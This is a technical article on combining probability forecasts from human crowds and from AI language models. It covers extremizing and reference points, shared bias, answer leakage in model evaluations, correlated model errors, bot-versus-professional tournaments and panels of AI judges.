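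Weights depend less on the base rate than recalibration does, but estimating them requires questions whose outcomes are known. Atanasov found that a record of about twenty questions was enough to start weighting people. Forecasters can build that record in a few months in a tournament, but it would take decades if every question took decades to resolve. The analyst could instead use records from short-term questions, on the untested assumption that the people who forecast those well also forecast long-term questions well.

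Reciprocal scoring, in which people earn points for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, can substitute for scoring against outcomes. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, an experiment on questions with known answers found it as accurate as ordinary scoring. It could supply weights for questions that nobody will resolve for decades, but not a recalibration intercept, because if both groups are too optimistic, the people who best predict the other group's forecasts will be too optimistic as well.

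## Where to move the average when forecasters share a bias

Suppose a crowd gives an event an average probability of 30%, and events of this kind happen 10% of the time. An analyst who has no track record for the crowd extremizes by √3, the cautious default factor. Extremizing away from 50% lowers the forecast to 19%, while extremizing by the same factor away from the 10% base rate raises it to 54%.

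The better answer depends on where the forecasters started. If they all began at 10% and moved to 30% because of evidence they found, 54% is reasonable, since each of them probably found a different part of that evidence. If they never thought about the base rate and began at 50%, what they learned counted against the event, and the forecast should fall below 30%. Even 19% is then too high, because it leaves out the base rate. An analyst who trusts the 10% base rate could add the crowd's evidence to it, which gives −2.20 + 1.73 × (−0.85) in log odds, or 2.5%.

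If x is the average's log odds, r the reference point's log odds and d the factor, extremizing gives

r + d(x − r) = dx + (1 − d)r

The reference point therefore only adds a constant, (1 − d)r, to every forecast. An analyst with enough resolved questions doesn't have to choose the reference point, because fitting an intercept and a slope to the average determines it. Without enough resolved questions, the analyst has to get it from another source.

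### When the average should move inwards

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. They find that the probability a decision maker should infer from several calibrated forecasts is sometimes less extreme than their average.

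A version of their loan example shows why. Two experts forecast whether a new borrower will default. At first they consider every default rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, so they start at 50%. After seeing t defaults among n past loans, the right forecast is (t + 1)/(n + 2). Each expert has seen two loans, so one who saw two defaults forecasts 75% and one who saw one default forecasts 50%. The decision maker hears only these forecasts but can work out the counts from them and pool the counts.

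| Forecasts | Simple average | Four different loans | One loan seen by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

With four different loans, the combined forecast is always at least as far from 50% as the average, because both forecasts include the 50% starting point and the decision maker needs to count it only once. In the last cell, the first expert saw two defaults, so the loan both experts saw must have defaulted. Together they saw only three loans, two of which defaulted, which gives 3/5. The average counted the shared default twice, so it has to move towards 50%.

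As the experts share more of their information, the average should move inwards for a wider range of forecasts. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that the best combination moved inwards in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and much more often when the base rate lay between the forecasts. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two people say 5% and 25%. Their simple average is 15%, but in log odds their evidence nearly cancels, and the log-odds average is 12%. Extremizing that away from the base rate by a factor of √3 gives 13%, still closer to the base rate than the simple average.

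Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on 1,056,724 home loans that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on 72,983 used cars that a retailer bought, of which 12.3% were defective. The forecasters were three statistical and machine-learning models. The method had the best logarithmic score on both datasets, but its lead was tiny. On the loans it scored 0.2327, compared with 0.2329 for a weighted sum of log odds without a base rate and 0.2347 for the simple average. They also chose one of the method's settings by how well it scored on the test data. The method moved the average inwards in about a fifth of cases.

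With that many outcomes, any fitted method can estimate the right reference point, so these tests are weak evidence about panels without track records. The theory also assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, or that the analyst has already recalibrated them. It explains how to handle shared information but not shared bias.

### Where human crowds seem to start

If human forecasters started from base rates, a line fitted to their averages would have the base rate as its reference point, the one value that the line leaves unchanged. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) allows a check, because it fitted an intercept and a slope to the simple average in two datasets.

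| Data | Intercept | Slope | Share of "yes" outcomes | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 Good Judgment Project questions | −0.42 | 3.44 | about 20% | 54% |
| 500 general-knowledge statements | −2.33 | 4.43 | 50% | 66% |

The reference point was far from the base rate in both cases. On the tournament line, an average of 30% becomes about 3%, although 30% is above the base rate. Those volunteers behaved more like people who had started near 50% than at 20%. Metaculus users seem to have been different, since the earlier test on Metaculus questions scored best when it extremized away from the 36% base rate. That test averaged log odds and gave recent forecasts more weight, so the crowds may differ less than its result suggests. Still, an analyst can't assume that a crowd starts from the base rate just because it should.

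The general-knowledge data contain a clear shared bias. About 100 people judged each statement, and the average was above 50% for about three-quarters of the statements, although only half were true. Powell and colleagues suggest that this is because the question writers made false statements by changing a key word in true ones, which left the impressive terminology in place. Writing a true statement that sounds silly is harder. The large negative intercept corrects for this bias, and an average of 66% or less moves down or stays the same.

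### Listening to a dissenting minority

A crowd's average can hide a small group who know something. Powell and colleagues look for such a group in the shape of the forecasts. If most people say about 20% and a few say 90%, the distribution has a long tail on the high side, which statisticians call positive skew. Probabilities near 0% or 100% are skewed anyway, because the scale ends there, so the researchers subtract the skew of a standard smooth distribution with the same mean and variance. They then fit

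corrected log odds = a + b × (log odds of the simple average) + c × ∛(excess skew)

to resolved questions. A positive c means that dissenting minorities have tended to be right, and the formula moves the forecast towards them. A negative c means that they have tended to be wrong.

Suppose 90 people say 20% and 10 say 90%, so the simple average is 27%. The excess skew is 1.87, and its cube root is 1.23. With the values fitted to the tournament data (a = −0.16, b = 4.88 and c = 3.08), the corrected forecast is 23%. The fitted line without the skew term gives 2%.

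They fitted the formula on nine-tenths of the questions and scored it on the rest, ten times over.

| Combination | Brier score, tournament | Brier score, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Log-odds average | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Five forecasters with the best records | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Simple average, intercept and slope | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Intercept, slope and skew | 0.046 | 0.098 |

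Adding the skew term improved the tournament score, lowering it by about a quarter. The gain comes mainly from a few questions on which the crowd was badly wrong. Among the twenty questions on which the last two methods differed most, three appear twice, including whether Viktor Yanukovich would leave office as Ukraine's president, so the 462 questions are not all separate events. Powell and colleagues estimate that the skew term needs at least 30 resolved questions with 30 forecasts each to help.

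It isn't certain that a well-informed minority causes the pattern. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they found only an association between skew and outcomes. An analyst who uses their suggested defaults (a of about −1, b of about 4 and c of about 2) on a different crowd is assuming that the crowd leans the same way and that its dissenters are also well informed.

### Asking forecasters what others will say

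Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate the crowd's starting point without past outcomes. Each person gives a probability and guesses the average of everyone else's probabilities.

The idea is that people who have evidence of their own expect others to have less of it. Suppose everyone starts at 70%. A person whose evidence takes them to 90% expects the others to be lower on average, perhaps at 80%, because many of them won't have seen anything so convincing. A person at 30% expects the others to be higher, perhaps at 50%. Only a person with no private evidence, who is still at 70%, expects the others' average to match their own forecast. So the analyst fits a straight line

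guess about others = β₀ + β₁ × own forecast

and finds the forecast at which the two are equal, which is β₀/(1 − β₁). In this example β₀ is 0.35 and β₁ is 0.5, which gives 70%.

The analyst then extremizes away from that point. Suppose the crowd's average is 60%. With a factor of 2.5, extremizing away from 50% gives 73%, while extremizing away from 70% gives 44%. The second method pushes the forecast further down because the crowd's evidence had already moved it down from 70%.

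Peker and Wilkening tested this on 908 tasks with 79 to 99 people each. The tasks included 678 science statements, 100 trivia questions about the American football draft, 80 questions about whether an artwork was worth more than $10,000, and 50 about whether a US state's largest city was its capital. People who don't know a state's capital tend to think it is the largest city, so most crowds' initial averages were too high on the capital questions. The table shows how often each method moved the average towards the right answer.

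| Extremizing away from | True statements moved up | False statements moved down | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 415 of 436 | 209 of 472 | 624 of 908 |
| Estimated starting point | 269 of 436 | 432 of 472 | 701 of 908 |

The estimated starting points were mostly above 50%, so the method lowered many averages that extremizing away from 50% raised. Lowering them improved the forecasts for far more false statements than it worsened for true ones. The mean Brier score was 0.056 lower than with simple extremizing at a factor of 2.5, and 0.066 lower at a factor of 3. The gain came largely from averages between 50% and 60%, and the median difference was close to zero.

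The method also beat four others that use the same two answers from each person. One gives more weight to people whose own forecast differs most from their guess of others' forecasts, another gives more weight to people who guess others' forecasts well, and the other two shift the average according to how it compares with the guesses. The method's mean Brier score was better than theirs by 0.020 to 0.032. But on the artworks and the football trivia, all the methods did about equally well.

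Extremizing away from 50% is a weak comparison for a crowd that leans towards "true". A single intercept fitted to past statements could have removed much of that lean, as it did in Powell and colleagues' similar data, but Peker and Wilkening were interested in cases with no past data. They still had to take the extremizing factor from earlier research. The proof also assumes that the world has only two possible states and that everyone understands how evidence relates to them. With more than two states, the line can give the wrong starting point. Peker and Wilkening left out two further tasks in which nearly everyone knew the answer, which pushed the estimated starting point outside the range from 0% to 100%. All the tasks had answers that people could already look up, so the method's value for forecasts of future events is still uncertain.

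### One question and no records

Satopää's regularized Bayesian aggregator needs even less, only a starting point and one forecast from each person on a single question. It adds noise to the model of partly overlapping information. The three unknowns are how much each person knows, how much any two people's knowledge overlaps and how noisy the forecasts are.

Forecasts on one question can't settle all three unknowns, but they do give some evidence about noise. Sensible people with the same starting point can disagree only so much, so if their forecasts are spread more widely than that, some of the spread must be noise. The program considers every combination of the three unknowns, weights each by how well it fits the forecasts, and averages the results. Given forecasts of 50%, 31%, 13%, 25% and 50% and a starting point of 50%, it estimates that about a third of the disagreement comes from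 different information and two-thirds from noise.

The aggregator extremizes more in larger crowds because it assumes that larger crowds know more in total. With fewer than about 20 people and very noisy forecasts, it can pull the average towards the starting point instead. According to *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, the aggregator's Brier score on the IARPA tournament data was about 20% lower than the simple average's and 10% to 25% lower than those of other common methods. Almost all of the gain came from better calibration.

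The Good Judgment Project did not routinely ask forecasters for their starting points, so Satopää and colleagues used 50%. They got very similar results when they instead used the average forecast on the third day of a question, when people are likely to have seen much the same evidence. The aggregator also reduced the crowd's optimism about change, although its model does not include bias. On questions far from their resolution, reducing this optimism helped more than combining people's information. Most of the events were unlikely, and the volunteers' forecasts were too close to 50%, so moving them away from 50% brought them closer to the right values. If a crowd had said 60% when 40% was right, the aggregator would have moved its forecast the wrong way.

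### A bias that leaves no trace in the forecasts

Suppose two crowds give exactly the same forecasts, scattered around 55%. The first crowd is unbiased, but everyone in the second is too high by 0.4 in log odds, so the right forecast there is 45%. If nobody in the second crowd is aware of the bias, people's guesses about one another's forecasts are also the same in both crowds. Any method that uses only these answers has to give both crowds the same combined forecast, so it must be wrong by at least 0.2 in log odds for one of them. Satopää and colleagues make the same point about their aggregator. They measure bias relative to the base rate, which nobody can estimate without outcomes.

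The choice of reference point does affect how much damage the hidden bias does. Suppose the crowd should have started at s and reached x, in log odds, but a shared bias of B raised both. Extremizing by d away from the crowd's actual starting point gives

(s + B) + d[(x + B) − (s + B)] = s + d(x − s) + B

so the bias stays the same size. Extremizing away from 50% gives d(x + B), which multiplies the bias by d. With a factor of 2.5, a bias of 0.4 would become 1.0. Peker and Wilkening's questions about other people therefore prevent extremizing from magnifying a shared bias, but they can't remove it. If a crowd starts from a mistaken belief, the method finds the mistaken belief.

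Extremizing away from the true base rate doesn't avoid the problem either. If the crowd started too high, the analyst mistakes part of the bias for evidence and multiplies it by d as well. To remove the bias, the analyst needs to know both where the crowd started and where it should have started. The 2.5% in the opening example comes from correcting a crowd that started at 50% when it should have started at 10%.

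Outside information about the right starting point is usually a base rate, which depends on which events are counted as the same kind. Ministers under criminal investigation, for example, are much more likely to leave office within three months than ministers in general. The rate can also change over time on a single website. Of the first 995 yes-or-no questions to resolve on Metaculus, 36% resolved "yes", but the running figure was between 28% and 37% for most of that time. With a factor of √3, starting from 28% instead of 37% changes a combined forecast near 50% by about eight percentage points.

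An analyst could also use an earlier forecast of the same question as the reference point, for instance when a website asks each year whether something will happen by 2030. Another option is to ask a second group with little specialist knowledge and use their average as the reference point for the specialists. If the second group has been well calibrated on similar questions, its average is also evidence about where the specialists should have started. Neither proposal seems to have had a proper test.

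### Corrections that go out of date

Even a correction fitted to outcomes works only while the crowd keeps making the same error. By Metaculus's own measure, its community forecast was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident from 2020 until late 2021. The larger number of forecasters may have improved the average, or users may have become more skilled, since they could learn from the community's forecast and its past results.

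A factor fitted to the early years would have overshot later on. If the community says 80% and 90% is right, a factor of 1.55 fixes the error almost exactly. If 80% is already right, the same factor moves the forecast to about 90% and worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.01, as much as the correction used to improve it. The best factor in the earlier test on 899 Metaculus questions was 1.55, but that test pooled all the years, so the factor was a compromise between a period that needed extremizing and one that needed very little.

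Refitting the factor on just the recent questions made little difference in an analysis of the Metaculus data. The analysis chose the best factor for the last 100 resolved questions and applied it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the median and from the log-odds average without extremizing. A hundred questions are also too few to estimate the factor well. With the 80 questions in Baron and colleagues' data, its standard error was about 0.45, so a short window can't reliably distinguish a crowd that needs a factor of 1.5 from one that needs no extremizing. A longer window gives a steadier estimate, but the crowd may have changed since the older questions. One compromise is to use the recent data but pull the estimated factor towards 1.

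Even if the forecasters don't change, the intercept can also go out of date when their website starts asking about less likely events and they don't notice.

Forecasters may also respond to the correction itself. Suppose a website announces that it multiplies the average log-odds by √3, and its forecasters want the published forecast to be right. Someone who believes the group's forecast should be 70% would state 62%, because the website will turn 62% into 70%. If everyone does this, the published forecast is the same as it would have been with neither the correction nor the adjustment. The stated forecasts still look underconfident, however, so an analyst who refits the factor will again get about √3, even though the correction no longer improves the published forecasts. Removing it would make them worse until people noticed.

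Scoring each person's own stated probability with the Brier score discourages this, but only weakly. Someone who believes 70% and says 62% worsens their expected score by only about 0.006, which may not deter them if they care more about the published number than about their place on a leaderboard.

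## Combining forecasts from several AI models

AI language models can also state probabilities when a program gives them a question, usually with recent news or a search tool. An analyst can combine several models' answers with the same formulas used for people's forecasts. However, a model can build up a far longer record of forecasts than a person, and different models tend to make the same errors.

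### Long records that soon go out of date

The median forecaster in the Good Judgment data answered 36 questions in two years. From 36 answers to questions close to 50–50, an analyst can estimate a person's optimism with a standard error of 0.33 in log odds. A language model can answer a thousand questions in a day, which cuts the standard error to 0.06. With that many answers, an analyst hardly needs shrinkage and can fit a separate intercept and slope for each model, which was barely worthwhile for tournament volunteers.

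However, the record belongs to one version of a model, and developers replace their models every few months. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran the same forecasting procedure with several models on 322 prediction-market questions, each at five dates. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.124, and GPT-5, released four months later, did worse, with 0.141. An older version's record is therefore only a rough guide to how well its replacement will forecast.

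The models have also not all answered the same questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* uses data from ForecastBench, a public test that collects unresolved questions and scores AI models and people once the answers are known. Between July 2024 and June 2026, ForecastBench gathered forecasts from 313 model configurations in 91 families. Only 70 families had a configuration in any group whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions, and only 22 did when the minimum was 4,000.

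A hierarchical model can treat a new version of an AI model as a new panel member and initially give it the average correction for the same developer's earlier models. Within a day, an analyst can also compare forecasts on shared questions to see whether the new version's probabilities are higher than the rest of the panel's.

### Questions whose answers are in the training data

An analyst could test a new model without waiting by using thousands of questions that have already resolved, but the model may have learned the answers in training. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage, because the outcome is stored in the model's parameters. Feature leakage occurs when a model receives information from after the forecast date while it forecasts, for example through a search engine.

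Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured the first kind by having fifteen models judge 208 statements without access to search. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to large commercial ones, and the statements were based on questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of those that resolved later. All eleven models that could be tested this way did better on the older questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

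Leakage also changed how the models ranked. On all 208 questions, the simple average of the ten commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.345 for the five small ones. Most of that gap disappeared on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, where the scores were 0.312 and 0.340. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 model rose from fourteenth to sixth. Weights based on the older questions would have favored models whose training data contained the answers.

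Using questions from before a model's cutoff also distorts recalibration. Only two of the eleven models gave significantly more extreme probabilities on these questions. A model that is right more often on them without being more confident looks underconfident, so a slope fitted to older questions will probably be too steep for new ones.

Search engines cause the other kind of leakage even when the analyst sets a date limit. Alur and colleagues asked one for information about the shares of the company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. Removing every result that another AI model flagged as a leak barely changed their system's Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they checked 502 search results by hand, they found 25 leaks, 9 of which the AI model had missed. Leaks were much more serious for one open-weight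 model from OpenAI, which appeared to beat all the others on the market questions. Its searches returned later information 17% of the time, which affected 57% of the questions.

The safest test uses events that have not happened yet. Researchers must then wait for the outcomes, and a model may be obsolete before it has a long record.

### Which way the models lean

Early studies found that models' forecasts leaned towards "yes". In 2024, Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues took the median of twelve models' forecasts of 31 events from a live tournament, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these medians and the forecasts of 925 people. The models' probabilities averaged above 50%, although only about half of the events happened.

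The weights in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* offer a check on more recent models. The paper sorts the 70 models into 16 overlapping groups whose members answered the same questions, and combines pairs of models with

combined forecast = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The weights need not add up to one. If they add up to 0.7, two forecasts of 60% become 42%, so a low total is a sign that the forecasts were too high. The paper also fits weights to the log odds, where the total works like an extremizing factor. These are the totals for the best pair in each group.

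| Newest models in the group | Groups | Total weight on probabilities | Total weight on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 or earlier | 9 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.76 to 1.58 |
| October 2025 or later | 7 | 0.99 to 1.06 | 0.81 to 1.10 |

The older groups' forecasts needed to come down by a fifth to a third, while the newer groups' needed no general reduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 belong to groups of both kinds, so this difference does not necessarily mean that developers have removed the bias towards "yes". Together in an older group, the two models needed a total weight of 0.78. When each was paired with GPT-5 Mini in a newer group, the totals were 0.99 and 1.03. Part of the change may come from the questions, which differed between the groups. Noise in the forecasts can also lower the total.

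Alur and colleagues report a different bias, which they call hedging. They say a model may answer 60% when the right probability is around 85%, and may give only 95% to a practically certain event because something unexpected could happen. They suspect the cause is the training stage in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

The pairs' weights don't show the same tendency. The total weight on log odds was below 1 in seven of the 16 groups and between 1.00 and 1.10 in another seven. No group reached 1.73, the √3 that Alur and colleagues use. The difference may arise because their system searches the news adaptively and averages ten runs, while most of the ForecastBench forecasts came from simpler set-ups. The fit also has no intercept, so a lean towards "yes" can distort the total weight. An analyst can't assume that one panel of AI models is underconfident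 because another was.

Some developers try to remove a bias before the model answers. Metaculus prompts its own programs to state what would happen if nothing changed, and tells them that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight because the world changes slowly. This is meant to counter the same overestimate of change that the tournament volunteers showed. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt was largely ineffective against hedging and that correcting the final number was more reliable.

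### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at an AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster, which gives a question to ten copies of the same model. Each copy searches the news on its own, choosing what to look up next based on what it has found, and produces a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, reads the reasoning of all ten, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. If it is confident, it may replace the average of the ten probabilities with a new forecast. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds of the resulting forecast by √3.

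Copies of one model share all of that model's lasting bias, so averaging them can remove only the variation between runs. If v is the variance of the forecasts from run to run on a question, the average of n runs lowers the expected Brier score by

v(1 − 1/n)

On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, a gain of 0.0042. This implies that v, the variance of a single run around the model's own average, is about 0.0047, so one run typically differs from that average by about seven percentage points. Ten runs provide nine-tenths of the gain that averaging an unlimited number would. The median and a trimmed mean did about as well as the simple average.

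Two ways of having a supervisor model combine the ten forecasts did worse than the simple average, apparently because the supervisor gave too much weight to outliers. It scored 0.1191 when it had to pick the best of the ten and 0.1168 when it could give any number but not search. A supervisor that could search scored 0.1125.

The largest gain came from the correction. The table gives Brier scores for the 498 questions. Without any correction the score was 0.1140.

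| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same set of questions | Fitted to another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds average, extremized | 0.1085 | | |
| Rising curve of any shape | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression on the probability | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, Alur and colleagues left out one question at a time and fitted the correction to the rest. The fixed factor did almost as well as this fitted correction, which had an unusual advantage in being fitted to hundreds of questions from the same source. A correction fitted to an older set of questions gave a little over half the gain of the fixed factor. The older questions may have had a different base rate. They also came from a study published in early 2024, and OpenAI gives o3's knowledge cutoff as 31 May 2024, so the model may have known some of the answers.

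The fall from 0.1140 to 0.1076 may not be entirely due to the correction. Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, including the supervisor, which alone accounts for an improvement of 0.0015. The extremized log-odds average in the second row scored 0.1085, and it can't include the supervisor because it starts from the ten separate forecasts. So the √3 factor by itself improved the score by at least about 0.005.

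Alur and colleagues kept a factor of √3 instead of 2.27, the best factor in hindsight, to avoid tailoring the system to one test. That choice seems wise given the results in the last column. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, which a factor of √3 changes substantially. The correction makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse, so its value depends on the quality of the search behind the forecasts.

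### Errors that models share

Different models make similar errors because their developers train them on much the same text and they read the same news. If the noise in any two models' forecasts has a correlation of ρ, the average of n models has a noise variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the noise in different models' forecasts has a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten models leaves 82% of one model's noise variance, and averaging a hundred leaves just over 80%. Averaging ten independent forecasters would leave 10%.

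Less accurate models can therefore be worth including if they make different errors. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts leaves 60% of the variance of a single model. Even if each of the five had 30% more variance, their average would have a variance of 0.78σ², which is less than that of the average of a hundred of the highly correlated models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* cites a 2026 study by Aitchison and colleagues in which the leading models' forecasts were often highly correlated, and somewhat weaker but more varied models added a good deal of information.

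Douven found weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Douven fitted a logistic regression, with one weight for each of the 15 models, to 160 older questions and tested it on 94 questions that no model could have seen. The regression's Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple average. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of statistical significance.

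Nine of the weights were negative, so a higher probability from any of those models lowers the combined forecast. Bates and Granger's formula produces negative weights when errors are strongly correlated. If two models share most of their errors, subtracting a fraction of one forecast from the other cancels part of the shared error. But estimating fifteen weights from 160 outcomes adds roughly 9% to the error variance even under ideal conditions, and conditions here were worse because the training data contained answers to the older questions.

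The gain also looks smaller beside another comparison. Someone who said 50% to every one of the 94 questions would have scored 0.25, better than the simple average and only slightly worse than the regression. Much of the improvement probably came from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. The simplest useful formula that Douven's search for a readable rule produced is

combined forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(Gemini Pro's forecast − Claude Haiku's forecast))

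which can never go below 27% or above 73%. It scored 0.243. The models had no news to work with, so there was little knowledge to combine. Alur and colleagues found the same with live prediction markets. On 64 of them that had closed, their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without.

### Can two weaker models beat a stronger one?

A company may be unable to use the best model because it costs too much or because the company's data must stay on its own computers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests whether two weaker models can replace the best one. In each of the 16 groups, the paper excludes the strongest single model and tries every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. It fits the weights on half of the questions and scores the pairs on the other half.

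In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of that model's Brier score. Adding more models hardly helped, as some combination matched or beat the strongest model in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five.

"At least one pair" is a generous standard because the researchers picked the winning pairs afterwards, by their scores on the test questions. With 136 pairs from a group of 18 models, some will come out ahead by luck. The more relevant figure for a company that had to choose its pair beforehand is the share of all pairs that succeeded, which was 28% with fitted weights and 6% with the simple average. The strongest model was also identified on the test questions, which makes it harder to beat, but this offsets only some of the pairs' advantage because there were many more pairs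 than models to pick from.

The split between the halves was also random. Many ForecastBench questions come in sets of related parts, such as whether two events will both happen and whether only the first will. Parts of one set could end up in both halves, which makes the test easier than forecasting next season's questions.

Part of the pairs' advantage over the strongest model comes from correcting bias, since the fitted weights can lower all of a pair's forecasts while the strongest model's forecasts stay unchanged. This seems to have mattered most in the older groups, where the pairs won by the widest margins. In one of these groups, the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, had a Brier score of 0.180. When the weights were applied to probabilities, 27 of the 28 pairs beat it, and the best pair scored 0.152. Only two pairs beat it when the weights were applied to log odds, a method that cannot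 lower all the forecasts together. If the gain had come mainly from combining models with different information, both methods should have worked.

The paper's control partly supports this reading. The best of the separately corrected weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups without any combining, but it matched the best pair in only 2. So correction alone accounts for a good share of the successes, and combining adds something more, although the best pair again had the advantage of being chosen from many more candidates. The control also left the strongest model uncorrected, so these results don't show how often two weaker models would beat a strong one whose own bias had been removed.

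### Teams of bots against professionals

Metaculus runs regular tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which people enter forecasting programs, or bots, built on AI models. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median probability within the bot team and within the professional team. The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for each tournament that included professionals.

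| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question 70%, a score of −20 means giving it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means giving it 69.8%. The difference in the summer of 2026 could easily be luck (p = 0.94). The p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so a real gap of six points in either direction would also fit the data. The professionals were still stronger individually, and four of the ten beat every individual bot.

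The team of ten bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, which corresponds to giving an outcome a probability of 62% instead of 70%. Among the American football fans, by contrast, adding people with poor records did no harm. Taking an average or a median doesn't help when most members share a weakness. Many of the bots are also similar to one another. In the spring tournament, Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173, all with the same basic prompt.

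Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), Metaculus' analysis of the spring tournament, describes a selection procedure that the website adopted in early 2025. The bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the top ten with the professionals on the other 99. Choosing and scoring the bots on the same questions would have inflated their score, because some would have been chosen for their luck on those questions. But the ranking came from the same season, so it was not available in advance. Someone who wanted to combine the best bots in January would have had to choose them from last year's results, and many of those bots would have changed their underlying model by then. If the summer team was picked in the same way, both points apply to its score.

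The spring analysis also included teams of other sizes. The best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored about −2, with the best result from a team of four. The score fell as teams grew beyond ten members and levelled off at around fifty. As with the pairs of weaker models, most of the gain came from the first few members.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most of the winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it, for instance at 2% and 98%. A team median of these bots therefore combines forecasts that have already been corrected individually. The cap suits a logarithmic score, under which forecasting 99.9% instead of 98% gains about two points when the forecast is right and loses about 300 when it is wrong. The higher forecast improves the expected score only if such forecasts fail less than about once in 150 times. The winners also used more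 research sources, 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the other bots, so recalibration alone can't explain their success.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers also use AI models to grade work such as essays, computer code and other models' replies to customers. These models can be lenient or severe, just as forecasters can be optimistic or pessimistic, and the same methods detect both biases.

Suppose three AI judges each score the same 200 answers from 0 to 10, and their averages are 7.9, 7.0 and 6.1. The first is 0.9 points more lenient than the panel and the third is 0.9 points more severe. If a judge's difference from the panel varies by 1.5 points from answer to answer, 200 answers are enough to estimate its average difference to within about 0.1 points, without knowing the right scores. As with forecasters, subtracting these differences changes the results only when the judges grade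 different batches. In that case, a 7.5 from the lenient judge becomes 6.6 and a 6.8 from the severe judge becomes 7.7, which reverses the order of the two answers.

For pass-or-fail grading, psychologists have long used a model for human examiners that fits AI judges too, the many-facet Rasch model:

log odds that judge j passes answer i = quality of answer i − severity of judge j

An answer that an average judge would pass 70% of the time has a quality of 0.85. A judge with a severity of 0.8 passes it 51% of the time, and one with a severity of −0.8 passes it 84% of the time. A computer estimates all the qualities and severities together, as in a hierarchical model of forecasters' biases. The judges don't all have to grade the same answers, but their batches have to overlap, or the computer can't distinguish a severe judge from a batch of bad answers.

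To find a leniency that all the judges share, people have to check a sample of the grades. Suppose a panel passes 80% of a model's answers, and a check shows that it passes 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. The share of good answers is then

(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 73%

This works only while the panel's error rates stay the same. A new model may write more persuasive bad answers. If the panel then passes 50% of them instead of 40%, the true share would fall to 67%.

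A check can also show that a judge errs in both directions. Alur and colleagues deliberately made their AI checker for leaks in search results severe, because they preferred false alarms to missed leaks. In the sample they reviewed by hand, it flagged 81 results, of which only 16 were real leaks, and still missed the nine leaks mentioned above. Making it more lenient would have reduced the false alarms but increased the misses. A severity correction moves a judge's threshold, but it can't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad.

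It also doesn't remove a preference that depends on the answer. A judge that favours long answers, or answers in its own style, grades some answers too high and others too low, so its average grade may look normal. An analyst can test for a preference for length by giving the judge a padded version and a short version of the same answer and comparing the grades.

Adding judges helps only if they make mistakes on different answers. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. Three copies of one model make nearly the same mistakes, so a panel of models from different developers is usually better, even if one of them is slightly less accurate.

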